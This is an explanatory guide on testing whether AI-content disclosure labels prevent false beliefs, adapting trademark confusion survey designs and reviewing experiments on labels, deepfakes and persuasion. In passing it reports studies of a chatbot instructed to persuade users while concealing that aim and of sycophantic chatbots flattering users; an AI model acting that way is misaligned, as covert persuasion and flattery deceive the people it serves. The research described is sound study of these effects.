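# How to Measure Whether AI Content Disclosures Prevent Audience Confusion

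## AI disclosures and the trademark confusion survey

An AI disclosure is any notice that someone made or altered content with artificial intelligence. The most familiar kind is a visible label on or beside the content, such as the words "AI-generated" in the corner of a picture. A disclosure can also be a warning that plays before a video, or data inside a file that software reads and displays. Laws in the European Union, China and California now require some form of disclosure, and the large social media platforms have their own rules.

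Realistic fakes have become cheap to make. According to *What's the harm?* (2026), by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, AI-generated false content accounts for nearly a quarter of everything the charity examines. Lawmakers expect people to be harder to deceive once they know that a video was made with AI. For about fifty years, companies in American trademark disputes have commissioned surveys on a related problem, whether a name or package misleads buyers. The same experimental design can show whether a label corrects a false belief.

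### Kinds of disclosure

A process label, such as "AI-generated", describes how content was made. A harm label indicates that content may mislead, whatever tool its maker used. Content can get one label without the other. For example, an AI picture of a sunset on a greeting card would get only a process label. If someone posted a genuine photograph of an old flood as if it showed this morning's, the photograph would get only a harm label.

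Other disclosures are hidden in the file. Provenance data record where a file came from and how people edited it. In one form, signed metadata, software attaches a note that AI made the file, with a digital signature that reveals any later change to the note. A watermark is a pattern in the pixels or sound that a detector can find but a person cannot perceive. In *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*, Massin (2026) mentions Google's watermark, SynthID, together with C2PA, an industry standard for provenance data. Metadata are easy to lose when people copy a file, and a watermark is harder to separate from the content. In the EU's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues (2026) therefore ask AI companies to use both in most cases.

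Neither affects viewers until an app reads it and displays something on the screen, so a survey of viewers can test only what the app shows them.

### Who has to disclose what

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) divide its duties between providers, which develop AI systems and put them on the market, and deployers, which use those systems professionally. Providers must build chatbots and similar systems so that people learn they are dealing with an AI, and must mark generated images, audio, video and text in a machine-readable form. Deployers must tell people when a system is reading their emotions or sorting them by biometric traits. They must also disclose deep fakes, as well as AI-written text that they publish to inform the public on matters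 of public interest.

The Act defines a deep fake as an image, sound recording or video that AI made or altered, that resembles something real, such as a person, building or event, and that "would falsely appear to a person to be authentic or truthful". So the legal duty already depends on what an audience would believe. Under the Commission's broad reading, deployers have to consider children, elderly people and others who know little about AI if they are likely to see the content. Content that would mislead only these viewers may still count as a deep fake.

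Text is exempt from disclosure if a person has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. An evidently satirical or fictional work needs only a notice that does not spoil it, and people who post for private, non-professional reasons do not have to disclose anything. Providers whose generative systems were on the market before August had until 2 December 2026 to start the machine-readable marking. A company that breaks the rules risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum is lower for small firms.

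Companies can show that they comply by following the voluntary code of practice. By 18 November, 266 organisations had signed it, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to the European Commission's list (2026). Deployers who sign promise to use an icon built around the letters "AI", or an equivalent label, that people can recognise at once without clicking. In a video, the icon or label appears at the beginning and, where possible, at regular intervals, because many viewers arrive late or see only a clip. Audio gets a short spoken notice at the start.

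The California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (2024) requires companies that provide image, video or audio generators to include a hidden disclosure in the content and to offer users the option of a visible one. Both duties took effect on 2 August 2026 for services with more than a million monthly users, according to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026). The state amended the Act on 30 September, with immediate effect. The amendment, SB 1000, removes the million-user threshold and rewrites the rules on detection and provenance, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's client alert *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026). Audiences in California may therefore see AI content that complies with the Act but has no visible label, because the user who made it declined the option.

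China also legally requires AI content to be marked and disclosed. *Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026) lists China with the EU and California, citing rules that the Cyberspace Administration of China issued in 2025.

Most people, though, see AI labels on social media, where the platform decides much of what they see. The EU's Digital Services Act lists prominent markings on deep fakes as one measure that very large platforms can take against systemic risks. The Act does not require this measure, but Rijsbosch and colleagues argue that official guidance has made it a clear expectation. Meta announced its labelling policy in February 2024 (Reinisch 2026, *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*). By August 2026, Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube were all applying labels automatically, though they missed many deep fakes.

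### What the rules assume

The European Commission says Article 50 is meant to reduce the risks of impersonation, deception, misinformation, manipulation and fraud. Its announcement of the code, *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026), says the requirements help people recognise AI content, "reducing the risk of deception and manipulation".

For a disclosure to prevent confusion, a viewer has to notice the label, understand it, draw a conclusion about what the picture shows, and let that conclusion replace the false belief she would otherwise have formed. The Commission's standard for a clear disclosure covers only the first two steps, requiring that people can notice it, understand it easily and have access to it. Bontcheva and colleagues write that the label is meant to inform people about artificial origin, not about whether the content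 is trustworthy. A broadcaster could follow every rule on size, wording and placement, and its audience could still believe that a politician gave a speech she never gave.

The EU's icon went through user tests in several member states, which measured perceived authenticity, noticeability, understanding and trust. Versions with a word such as "modified" beside the letters did significantly better on noticeability and clarity. Because that result compares icons with each other, it doesn't show how many false beliefs any of them prevents. The natural way to measure that is to compare content that has an icon with the same content without one.

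Rijsbosch and colleagues cite several studies in which labels helped people recognise AI content or resist misinformation, and others that found side effects or confusion about what the labels meant. AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms and public values, argues that a generic "AI-generated" label is often too uninformative to achieve even basic transparency, and that much depends on the label's purpose.

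### What trademark courts ask

A trademark is a sign, usually a name or logo, that buyers use to recognise where a product comes from. Its owner can sue a competitor who uses something too similar. To win in the United States, the owner must show that it holds a valid mark, that the competitor is using the disputed one in commerce, and that this use is likely to confuse consumers. Brown, Brison and Batista (2019) explain in *An Empirical Examination of Consumer Survey Use in Trademark Litigation* that the third point is the core of the case. Courts commonly ask whether an appreciable share of ordinary, reasonably careful buyers is likely to be mistaken about who makes, approves or sponsors a product. Only this kind of mistake counts as confusion in the legal sense, so misjudging a product's price or quality does not.

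When Adidas sued Skechers, it claimed that shoppers would mistake the Skechers Onix for an Adidas Stan Smith. Confusion can also run the other way, as when Wreal, a small company with a video service called FyreTV, complained that people connected its name with Amazon because of Amazon's later and far better known Fire TV. *The Use of Surveys in Lanham Act Cases* (Giri and Herscovici, 2023) uses both disputes to show how the direction of the alleged confusion determines whom to survey (the Lanham Act is the American trademark statute). In the shoe case, the right respondents are Skechers' actual and potential customers, since only they could buy the wrong pair.

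Judges weigh surveys alongside other evidence when deciding whether a trademark is likely to cause confusion. Each federal appeals court has its own list of factors, eight in the Ninth Circuit and thirteen in the Federal Circuit. The lists overlap on factors such as how strong the older mark is, how similar the two marks are, what kind of goods they appear on, and whether anyone has actually mixed them up. A survey can be evidence on several of these factors.

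The legal question in a trademark confusion case is what thousands of buyers think, and a judge who has spent weeks on the case is a poor stand-in for an ordinary shopper. Real cases of confusion are also hard to collect, because a buyer who is still confused has no reason to complain. So parties began to survey buyers. Two formats became standard. The Eveready format shows respondents one product and asks who makes it, while the Squirt format shows them both parties' products.

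Some courts were reluctant to admit confusion surveys. Others have held the lack of one against a plaintiff, especially a large company that could have paid for it, and a few have faulted defendants for not having one, though defendants carry no burden of proof on confusion. Brown and colleagues reviewed 843 federal infringement and dilution cases from 2007 to 2017 and concluded that parties used surveys less often than the research literature recommends.

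### Test group, control group and net confusion

Suppose an old biscuit company uses a red crown as its logo, and a newcomer starts selling biscuits with a similar crown on the packet. The old company commissions a survey of 400 biscuit buyers. If the interviewers simply showed everyone the new packet and asked who makes it, they would get some wrong answers but could not tell how many were caused by the crown. Some people guess, and others name the biggest biscuit company they know, whatever packet they see. Survey experts call these false answers, which people give for reasons unrelated to the feature being tested, noise.

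To measure the noise, the researchers split the 400 at random into two halves. The test group sees the new packet as sold. The control group sees the same packet with a plain star in place of the crown. Everything else stays the same, including the questions. In the test group, 60 of 200 people (30%) say that the old company makes or approves the biscuits. In the control group, 16 of 200 (8%) say so, although there is no crown to mislead them. Net confusion is the difference:

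30% − 8% = 22%

The 8% is the estimate of noise, and the 22 points are the estimate of what the crown did.

Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average in age, shopping habits, knowledge of biscuits and traits the survey didn't ask about, so any difference in their answers comes from the crown or from luck. If the researchers had shown the crown to one town and the star to another, the gap might reflect how well each town knew the old company. With 200 people in each group, the 95% margin of error is about 7 points either way, so the survey supports a figure between 15% and 29%. Giri and Herscovici describe the same design for advertising, in which one group sees the advertisement with the disputed claim, the other sees it without, and the difference in answers is attributable to the claim. But if the star packet, which serves as the control, itself reminds people of the old company,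 the 8% is too high and the 22% too low.

Experiments on AI labels often report results in standard deviations, which measure how widely individual answers spread around the average. Researchers ask people to rate, for example, how likely it is that an event happened on a scale from 1 to 7, then divide the difference between the labelled and unlabelled groups' averages by the standard deviation. If people who saw no label average 4.5, people who saw one average 4.0, and the standard deviation is 1.5, the label lowered belief by 0.5 ÷ 1.5, or about 0.33 standard deviations. If the answers follow a bell curve, a typical person in the unlabelled group then believes the claim more strongly than about 63% of the labelled group. Standard deviations let readers compare studies that used different scales, but they don't show how many people still hold the false belief, which a trademark court would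 want to know.

### Where the two meet

Both kinds of test measure whether words or signs on an object change what people believe about it, and in neither does the literal truth of the words settle the matter. The makers of the sweetener Splenda advertised it as "Made from Sugar", which was accurate because the manufacturing process starts with sugar. A competitor sued for false advertising, and the court admitted a survey on whether buyers took the phrase to mean that Splenda contained sugar or was natural. In an earlier dispute over infant formula, however, another court refused to let a survey decide the meaning of a literally true claim. An "AI-generated" label can also be accurate and still mislead people, for instance into thinking that an event in a touched-up photograph never took place. The comparison is an analogy, since Giri and Herscovici write about shoes and sweeteners, but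 the logic of comparing two groups does not depend on the product.

The main difference is that a trademark survey usually tests whether a mark causes confusion, while a disclosure test measures whether a notice removes it. If the biscuit numbers are reversed, 30% of people who see a fake video without a label believe it is genuine, compared with 8% of those who see it with one. The label has cut the false belief by 22 percentage points, and here a large drop means the label worked. The remaining 8% need more careful interpretation than in the biscuit survey, because some may be guessing and others may have read the label and believed the video anyway. Comparing the two groups doesn't show how many people are in each category. Trademark lawyers face the same problem when a company prints a disclaimer on its packet denying any connection with a better-known brand and a court wants to know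 whether buyers take it in.

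## Deciding which false belief the disclosure should prevent

Most trademark disputes come down to some version of the question "What do consumers believe?", according to Beebe, Germano and colleagues (2023). Interviewers have to ask about a particular belief rather than confusion in general, and the share of respondents who are confused can range from almost none to a majority depending on which belief they ask about.

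### Source, affiliation and sponsorship

American law recognises three broad kinds of confusion. Confusion about source is a mistake about who makes a product, as when a shopper takes the Skechers Onix for an Adidas shoe. Confusion about affiliation is a mistaken belief that two businesses are connected. In one case, a shop that legitimately resold a brand's dietary supplements advertised this on Google, and the court thought customers might take the shop for an affiliate of the brand. Confusion about sponsorship is a mistaken belief that the trademark's owner approved the product. Kugler (2017), in *The Materiality of Sponsorship Confusion*, gives the example of a "Chicago Cubs" T-shirt. Buyers know that a baseball team doesn't make shirts, but many assume that the team approved this one. The Lanham Act covers all three kinds in the section titled *False designations of origin, false descriptions,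 and dilution forbidden* (official text on GovInfo).

Courts were slow to accept the wider kinds of confusion. In 1912 a federal court let a company sell ice cream under the name Borden, although another company already sold milk under it, because the two did not compete. Judges relaxed this rule in the mid-twentieth century, and Lemley and McKenna (2009), in *Irrelevant Confusion*, argue that they went much too far. In one of their examples, the brewer Anheuser-Busch successfully sued a humour magazine for printing a parody advertisement for a beer called "Michelob Oily". Only 6% of people surveyed thought Michelob was really selling such a beer, but a majority thought the magazine needed the brewer's permission to run the advertisement.

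Hardly anyone was confused about the source, but most people were counted as confused about permission. That label is strange, because a reader can think the law requires permission and still know that nobody gave it. Lemley and McKenna doubt even the 6%, which they suggest may result more from how confusion surveys work than from what the public believes.

They would have courts presume harm only when buyers are mistaken about who is responsible for a product's quality. For other mistakes, the trademark owner would have to prove that the false belief affects what people buy, which lawyers call materiality. Kugler surveyed people about sports shirts, car accessories, souvenirs, parodies and film titles to find out how often sponsorship affects what they buy. It was material to about half of consumers, and to fewer for parodies and public symbols.

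### Four beliefs about AI content

Neither trademark law nor the AI Act has an equivalent list for AI content, but by analogy a tester can separate four things that a viewer may get wrong. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2026) mentions two well-known cases that help distinguish these errors. One is an AI-generated picture of an explosion near the Pentagon, which caused a dip in the stock market. The other is a set of fabricated images, shared by Donald Trump during the 2024 election campaign, that seemed to show Taylor Swift supporting him.

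| Belief | Example question | Correct answer | The disclosure succeeds if |
|---|---|---|---|
| How someone made the content | Did AI generate this picture of the Pentagon? | Yes | More people answer "yes" than without the disclosure |
| Whether the event or claim is true | Was there an explosion near the Pentagon? | No | Fewer people answer "yes" |
| Whether the person shown said, did or approved it | Did Taylor Swift give Trump the support these images show? | No | Fewer people answer "yes" |
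| The later judgement, such as an attitude, a vote or a purchase | Would you sell your shares today? | None | People who saw the picture with a disclosure sell no more often than people who never saw it |

The first two false beliefs, about how a picture was made and whether the event it shows happened, are easy to confuse, and the AI Act's definition of a deep fake combines them in the phrase "authentic or truthful". A viewer can know that AI generated the Pentagon picture and still believe in the explosion, because she takes the picture for an illustration of real news. Another viewer may reject the explosion but assume that a prankster made the picture by hand in Photoshop. He is wrong only about the method, so an "AI-generated" label would do little for him. Process labels address the first belief and harm labels the second, and the two can affect behaviour differently. According to *Unspectacular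 Feed* (2026), harm labels are better suited to discouraging people from sharing misinformation.

The belief about the person shown is the one most similar to sponsorship confusion. Knowing how the content was made isn't enough to determine whether that belief is true. Suppose a senator approves an AI-dubbed Spanish version of her own speech. The label "AI-generated" is accurate, but a viewer who concludes from it that someone is impersonating her has been misled by the disclosure. The wording problem in the parody beer example also applies here, because whether the senator gave her approval is a different question from whether anyone should have asked for it.

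A later judgement, such as a decision to sell shares, can't be marked right or wrong by itself. People sell shares for many reasons, some of them good, so a sale is evidence of deception only if the fake picture prompted it. A tester therefore needs to know how people behave when they haven't seen the picture.

AI-generated images can accompany true claims as well as false ones. One of the posts that Höltervennhoff and colleagues showed to 1,354 people in the United States and the EU paired an AI-generated image with the true claim that Lady Gaga would appear in the second season of *Wednesday*. The correct answers are that AI made the picture and that the claim is true. A viewer who sees the label and stops believing the claim has made an error, and in the experiment labels did lower belief in true claims of this kind. A tester who counted any fall in belief as success would have recorded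 that error as a benefit. It is safer to write down the correct answers for every item before the survey starts and score respondents against them.

Which false belief to prioritize depends on what the disclosure is for. The EU's code of practice aims only to inform people that content is artificial, so a test of it only needs to ask what they believe about the content's origin. The European Commission also hopes that labels will reduce deception, and testing that requires asking what people believe about the event and the person as well.

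### How far the beliefs move together

If the four always rose and fell together, it would be enough to ask whichever question is easiest. Several experiments show that they don't.

In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) had 1,601 Americans read an AI-written message in favour of one of four policies. Few people have firm views on these policies, which included letting colleges pay student athletes, so there was room to persuade. The researchers told a third of the participants that an expert AI model had written the message, told another third that a human policy expert had, and did not tell the rest who wrote it. Everyone rated their support for the policy from 0 to 100 before and after reading.

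The labels were very effective at informing people about authorship. Across the two labelled groups, 92% believed the label. In the AI-label group, 94.6% thought that an AI was the author, compared with 31% of people who saw no label. The messages moved support by 9.74 points on average, but the shift was almost identical with and without the AI label. The estimated difference was 0.11 points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2 points either way, so it is unlikely that the label removed even a quarter of the messages' effect. Judgements of the messages' accuracy and intentions to share them didn't differ significantly either.

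These results call for some caution because the label described an *expert* AI model, which is more flattering than the labels platforms put on posts, and the data come from 2024. When the researchers dropped the 86 people who had not believed their label, the AI label did 1.82 points worse than the human one, a difference just short of statistical significance. Older participants were also less persuaded by the "AI" message than by the "human" one.

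In a British experiment, an AI label lowered how accurate people thought an article was but did not change their opinion of its subject (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025, *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*). In mid-2024, a probability sample of 3,861 adults, recruited from randomly drawn addresses, read an article laid out like a BBC News page about universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone. For half of them, the article ended with an "AI" icon and a sentence stating that ChatGPT had generated the report.

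The label lowered perceived accuracy by 0.163 points on a five-point scale, about 4% of the scale's range. Interest in learning more fell by 0.096 points on a four-point scale. Support for basic income fell by 0.022 points on a five-point scale, a change not statistically distinguishable from zero (p = 0.616), and general worry about online misinformation did not change. Wang and colleagues suggest that support for a policy depends on settled political views, which one article and its label can hardly change.

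That explanation is plausible, but another possibility is that the article persuaded nobody, which would have left no influence for the label to remove. Wang and colleagues couldn't rule this out because they asked about basic income only once, after every participant had read a version of the article. Gallegos and colleagues avoided this problem by asking before and after.

The two experiments also differed on perceived accuracy, which fell in Britain but not in America. The "expert" wording may be part of the reason, and so may familiarity with generative AI. About half of the British participants who were asked had heard little or nothing about it, or weren't sure. The label lowered perceived accuracy less when the researchers first gave people a short explanation of the technology. So test designers can't assume that even the inference from "an AI wrote this" to "this is less likely to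 be true" is always equally strong.

Warnings can also lower trust in a chatbot without much reducing its influence. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), 2,610 people discussed a real personal dilemma with a flattering chatbot. Warnings about the flattery lowered trust by between 0.11 and 0.18 standard deviations, but had only limited effects on how far people went along with the chatbot's advice.

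Experiments with fake videos of politicians are the most awkward evidence for anyone who wants to measure deception alone. *Radical Right-Wing Political Deepfakes Can Successfully Delegitimize Targeted Political Actors* (2026), by Hameleers, van der Meer, Tulin and Dobber, covers experiments with more than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands. *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026) describes them in detail. In 2021 the researchers showed some Americans a deepfake of Nancy Pelosi seeming to sympathise with the rioters who had broken into the Capitol. Some Dutch participants saw a deepfake of Sybrand Buma, a moderate Christian Democrat, giving an anti-immigrant speech. Other participants watched genuine political speeches. The participants answered questions three times within a week.

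On average, people in both countries found the fakes far less believable than the real videos. Their opinion of the politicians still fell, and it fell most among those who had already liked them. The Americans thought less of the speaker but did not view the Capitol riot, which she seemed to defend, any more favorably. Most of the drop in opinion had faded by the end of the week.

The harm to the politicians' reputations doesn't seem to have depended on viewers believing the videos. Low average belief in the Pelosi video doesn't prove this, because a gullible minority could account for all the harm to her reputation. But some participants read a point-by-point fact-check straight after the video, and it made them even less likely to think the footage was real without repairing the politicians' reputations. If the harm had depended on belief, it should have decreased too. An earlier experiment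 in the same two countries, *Distorting the truth versus blatant lies* (2024), supports the same conclusion. Its 1,187 participants found a deepfake with plausible content much more credible than deepfakes with implausible content, but the implausible ones did more damage to the politician.

This research tested fact-checks rather than AI labels, and its clips had small visual glitches and voices imitated by actors. Still, the results are consistent with *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, which found that fakes can influence people who have read a warning about them.

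People's beliefs can also change while their opinions stay the same. Hameleers and Marquart showed people an authentic video with an accusation that it was misinformation or disinformation. The accusation made people find the video less credible, and the effect lasted for three days, but their preferences on the policy in question did not change.

Researchers often measure only whether people find a video credible. *Beyond Credibility* (Weikmann et al., 2025) objects that this misses false beliefs and changed attitudes. By that measure, the Pelosi video would have seemed nearly harmless.

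### When persuasion is not confusion

The result from Gallegos and colleagues looks like a failure of labelling only if changing one's mind counts as being misled, and there is a good case that it doesn't. The researchers had corrected the factual errors in the messages by hand. Someone who reads an accurate argument for paying college athletes, knows that an AI wrote it and is persuaded holds no false belief that a label could remove.

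Of the participants who saw no label, 39% wrongly thought that a human had written the message. On average, correcting that belief did not change how much the message persuaded people. In trademark terms, the mistake about authorship was real but immaterial, like the mistake of a Cubs fan who would have bought the shirt anyway. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that an authorship label doesn't weaken a sound argument, but weak evidence about whether labels protect people from falsehoods.

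Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) offers a way to test how far this defence goes. In July 2026, 1,500 British adults chatted with a bot instructed to persuade them to support a policy using facts and evidence, and not to reveal that goal. One group saw no disclosure. Another saw the EU's "AI generated" badge on a card before the chat, and a banner throughout it. The third saw the same badge, but the card also warned that the bot was instructed to change their opinion and hide the attempt, and quoted those instructions.

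Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 with no disclosure and by 13.1 with the badge. The researchers could rule out any effect of the badge larger than 3.7 points. Nearly everyone in the badge group noticed it, and 97.8% remembered it afterwards. But it told them nothing new, since 98% or 99% of people in all three groups said that they had been talking to an AI. Researchers measuring only attitudes would have concluded that the label was useless, without learning that hardly anyone held the false belief it was supposed to correct.

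With the warning about the bot's purpose, the shift dropped to 6.3 points. So about half of the persuasion depended on people not being shown the bot's aim and instructions. That weakens the defence, since a person can know that she is talking to an AI, hear only accurate facts, and still be wrong about why it chose those facts and left out others. Purpose may belong with the four beliefs wherever content argues a case. In an exploratory measure, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found that people who had seen the warning scored 0.71 points higher on a seven-point scale of awareness that someone had tried to persuade them.

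However, even the participants who saw no warning were only partly ignorant, because the researchers had told everyone that the conversation came from a campaign promoting the policy. A smaller shift in attitude also doesn't necessarily mean more accurate beliefs. A warning that someone wants to change your mind may help you notice a one-sided selection of facts, or it may make you resist good evidence. People who saw the warning argued back more in their heads, which could happen in either case. To tell the two apart, a tester would have to measure what people believed about the facts of the policy, not just their attitudes toward it, and check whether the warning made those beliefs more accurate.

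The defence doesn't apply to the Pelosi video, which contained no accurate argument. But many viewers weren't confused either, if confusion means a false belief. Trademark law treats this sort of damage separately, as dilution. A company can sue for dilution when someone harms the reputation or distinctiveness of its famous mark, even if no buyer is mistaken. When the television series *Heroes* showed a character mangling her hand in an Insinkerator waste disposal unit, the manufacturer, Emerson Electric, sued NBC for both dilution and confusion, claiming that the scene showed its product in an unsavoury light and that viewers would think Emerson had given permission.

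A survey about the scene would have needed a separate question for each claim, and a test of AI labels needs one too. A label could prevent the confusion completely, persuading every viewer that Pelosi never gave the speech, and still leave her approval rating as low as the fake had made it.

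## Choosing the survey questions

A careless survey question can create the belief it is meant to measure. If an interviewer asks a shopper whether two soft drinks come from the same company, the shopper may be considering the possibility for the first time. Trademark experts try to avoid this and rely mainly on three survey formats. Eveready and Squirt surveys measure confusion between companies, and Teflon surveys measure whether people treat a word as a brand name.

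### The Eveready format

Union Carbide sold batteries and flashlights under the name Eveready. In 1969 a company called Ever-Ready began importing lamps and small bulbs under its own name, and Union Carbide sued. Its survey expert had interviewers show people a picture of an Ever-Ready lamp. According to a history of confusion surveys by Jerre Swann, a retired trademark lawyer, in The Trademark Reporter (2023), the interviewers asked who "puts out" the lamp, then "What makes you think so?", and finally what other products the same company puts out. They never mentioned Union Carbide or batteries, so anyone who brought these up did so from memory, which is still the defining feature of the format.

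Only 6 of about 1,000 people (0.6%) named Union Carbide as the lamp's maker. Another 551 (54.6%) said the maker also sold batteries or other Union Carbide products. The appeals court counted both groups as confused, 55.2% in all (1976 opinion, on Justia). Few people knew who made Eveready batteries, and the court reasoned that a buyer can confuse two companies without knowing either one's name.

The trial judge had given the survey little weight, and some of his doubts are still instructive. In a parallel survey on the bulbs, about 59% of people answered "Ever-Ready" because the name was on the pack, so their answers showed only that they had read it. Another 179 people first said they didn't know who made the bulbs, but 48 of them named batteries or flashlights at the last question, and the expert counted them as confused. The judge thought the questions had led them to those answers. The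 appeals court said the answers were equally consistent with real confusion about a company they hadn't named.

The court did agree with him about an extra question in the bulb survey, which asked whether people had seen the company's advertising. Ever-Ready hardly advertised, so the question could only remind people of Union Carbide's advertisements. The court refused to count the 57 people whom the expert had classed as confused based on that question.

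Swann thinks that even the lamp survey overstated confusion. Eveready was so dominant in batteries that the name alone may have made people say "batteries", regardless of who they thought had made the lamp. Union Carbide's expert used no control group, so we can't tell how many people did this. Because Domino was a leading sugar brand, Swann suspects the same problem in a later survey, in which 71% of household shoppers said that the company behind Domino's pizza also made sugar.

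Interviewers now usually ask who "makes or puts out" the product, because "puts out" alone sounds archaic. They often add questions about approval and affiliation, let people say they don't know, and use a control group. Experts still disagree about whether to leave the product in front of respondents. Critics say that leaving it there turns the survey into a reading test, while removing it creates a memory test. Swann would base the choice on how people shop. He would leave the lamp in view because buyers examine lamps closely, but he might take away a cheap packet of bulbs.

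### A worked example: Bad Spaniels

VIP Products sells Bad Spaniels, a dog toy that imitates a bottle of Jack Daniel's whiskey. In the dispute over the toy, which reached the Supreme Court in 2023, Jack Daniel's relied on an online Eveready survey that Gerald Ford ran in 2015. The trial judge gave the survey considerable weight. Keyes describes the case in *Will Bad Spaniels' New "Disclaimer" Keep VIP Products Out of the Doghouse?*.

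Ford recruited people aged 21 or over who expected to buy a dog toy within six months, and set quotas for age and sex. A computer randomly assigned 211 of them to the test group, who saw pictures of the toy and its hang tag. They answered these questions in order:

1. "Who or what company do you believe makes or puts out this product?"
2. What other products, if any, does that company make or put out?
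3. Did the maker have the authorization or approval of any other company? If so, which?
4. Does the maker have a business affiliation or connection with any other company? If so, which?

The first two questions are about source, the third about sponsorship and the fourth about affiliation. The open questions come first because the later ones suggest that another company might be involved. Even in the later questions, respondents had to name the company themselves. One weakness is that the tag carried a very small disclaimer naming the Jack Daniel distillery, which could have given the name to anyone who read it.

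Ford counted everyone who named Jack Daniel's at least once. In the test group 62 of 211 people did so, compared with 1 of 207 in the control group, who saw a different product:

62 ÷ 211 = 29.38%

1 ÷ 207 = 0.48%

29.38% − 0.48% = 28.90% net confusion

Of the 62 respondents who named Jack Daniel's, 23 did so in answer to the approval question and 4 in answer to the affiliation question. So at least 35 named it in answer to the first two questions, before any question mentioned a possible second company.

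### Deciding which written answers count

Open questions produce written answers that someone has to sort into categories, which researchers call coding. Small coding decisions can change the result a great deal. When Keyes repeated the Bad Spaniels survey in 2023 to test a new disclaimer, 67 of 211 people named Jack Daniel's. Another 12 wrote "liquor" and 5 wrote "Tennessee Whiskey". He did not count these 17 as confused and warned that his figure might be too low. Counting them would have raised the confusion rate from about 32% to about 40%.

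It is unclear whether the 17 were confused. "Tennessee Whiskey" probably refers to Jack Daniel's, but someone might write "liquor" only because the toy is shaped like a bottle. The control group helps if researchers code its answers by the same rules. If many people who see an ordinary bottle-shaped toy also write "liquor", the word is weak evidence of confusion.

### Little-known brands

An Eveready survey can detect confusion only if respondents already know the brand. For years, many experts and some courts concluded that it suited only "top-of-mind" brands, the ones people name spontaneously when asked about a type of product. In 2018 a federal court in New York repeated this rule in a footnote as if everyone agreed. Kirk Fair, Cacciola and Hadley (2018), in *Trademark Confusion And The Confusing Eveready Survey*, called the court's assertion contentious.

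Hal Poret, who has run more than 500 trademark surveys, tested the rule in The Trademark Reporter (2019). He asked people to list every brand they knew in a category and picked three that few mentioned: Fanta (named by 6.3% for soft drinks), Fila (5.3% for sneakers) and Kix (3.0% for cereals). He then showed other people an invented product with the same or a similar name, such as Fanta juice or Kixx snack bars, and asked about the maker's other products and about affiliation or approval. Between 25% and 56% gave answers he coded as confusion. A similar name reminds people of a brand much more strongly than the word "cereal" does, so a brand doesn't need to be top-of-mind for these questions to detect confusion.

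Bruce Isaacson and Keith Botner replied in The Trademark Reporter (2021) that Poret had measured the wrong kind of awareness. His three brands were ones that most people recognise when they see the name. They ran similar surveys on three brands that fewer people recognise:

| Product shown | Existing brand | Recognise the existing brand | Coded as confused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fanta juice | Fanta soda | 93.0% | 56.0% |
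| Kixx snack bars | Kix cereal | 79.5% | 25.0% |
| Pheela sneakers | Fila sneakers | 78.9% | 30.5% |
| Jones juice | Jones soda | 35.5% | 18.0% |
| PF Phlyers sneakers | PF Flyers sneakers | 30.1% | 5.0% |
| Maepoe snack bars | Maypo cereal | 19.0% | 0.0% |

The pattern supports them, although it rests on six brands, and neither study had a control group. The coding was also generous. Poret counted "cereal" as confusion with Kix, but several companies make both cereal and snack bars, so some people may have guessed. The 5% for PF Phlyers included general references to footwear and clothing. When Isaacson and Botner counted only people who named PF Flyers, the figure fell to zero.

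A low confusion score can also be correct. Poret imagines a company that sells weapons only to the military and another that uses the same name on a household product. Shoppers have never heard of the weapons company, so they aren't confused, and a survey that finds no confusion is accurate. The format fails when an obscure brand sits on the same shelf as its imitator, because respondents see only one of the two names that real shoppers would see together.

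### The Squirt format

For brands that shoppers see together, experts use the Squirt format, named after the Eighth Circuit's *Squirtco v. Seven-Up Company Usa* (1980). SquirtCo already sold a grapefruit drink called Squirt when Seven-Up launched a soft drink called Quirst. SquirtCo's interviewers played radio advertisements for both drinks to people in Chicago. In Phoenix, people heard only the two names. The interviewers asked whether the same company or different companies put out the drinks, and then asked, "What makes you think that?"

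Swann considers this one of the most flawed surveys he has come across. People usually choose soft drinks by sight, but the survey didn't show anyone a bottle. Seven-Up objected that the question encouraged guessing because it offered only "same" or "different", not "I don't know". The trial court also misused the follow-up question. In Phoenix, 61 of 476 people (13%) said "same company". Another 53 (11%) said "different companies", but the court added them to the total because it thought their reasons showed confusion.

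Most experts now use a line-up instead of a pair. In a 1993 dispute over two barbecue sauces, Bull's-Eye and Raging Bull, shoppers looked at a display of ten products as if they were thinking of buying one. The test group's display included Raging Bull. Interviewers cleared the display away, then showed Bull's-Eye and four other products one at a time. They asked whether each was the same brand as something the shoppers had just seen, or came from the same company. Subtracting the control group's answers left 26% who connected the two sauces.

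### Whether the question suggests the answer

The main objection to Squirt surveys is that they prompt people to find a connection. The survey in the Exchequer Court of Canada's *Seven-Up Co. v. Heavey* (1964) did this particularly bluntly. Respondents saw two columns of soft drinks, with 7-Up in one and Mugs-Up in the other. The instructions said that some drinks on the right might come from the same companies as those on the left, and asked people to match them. Anyone looking for a match would notice that both names contained "Up".

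A question can also be leading without a line-up. In an American case about the game Donkey Kong, interviewers asked whether the makers had the approval of the people behind the King Kong films. The court called this an obvious leading question. In another case, the judge found that asking whether two advertisements came from the same company gave the impression that they were related.

The line-up can also affect the answers. Swann describes a survey on food processors in which the defendant's was the only one without a feeding chute, so it "stood out like a bearded man in a lineup". Research on police line-ups has found that witnesses tend to pick whoever looks most like the offender, even if the resemblance isn't close. Showing products one at a time, as in the barbecue sauce survey, makes respondents less likely to choose this way.

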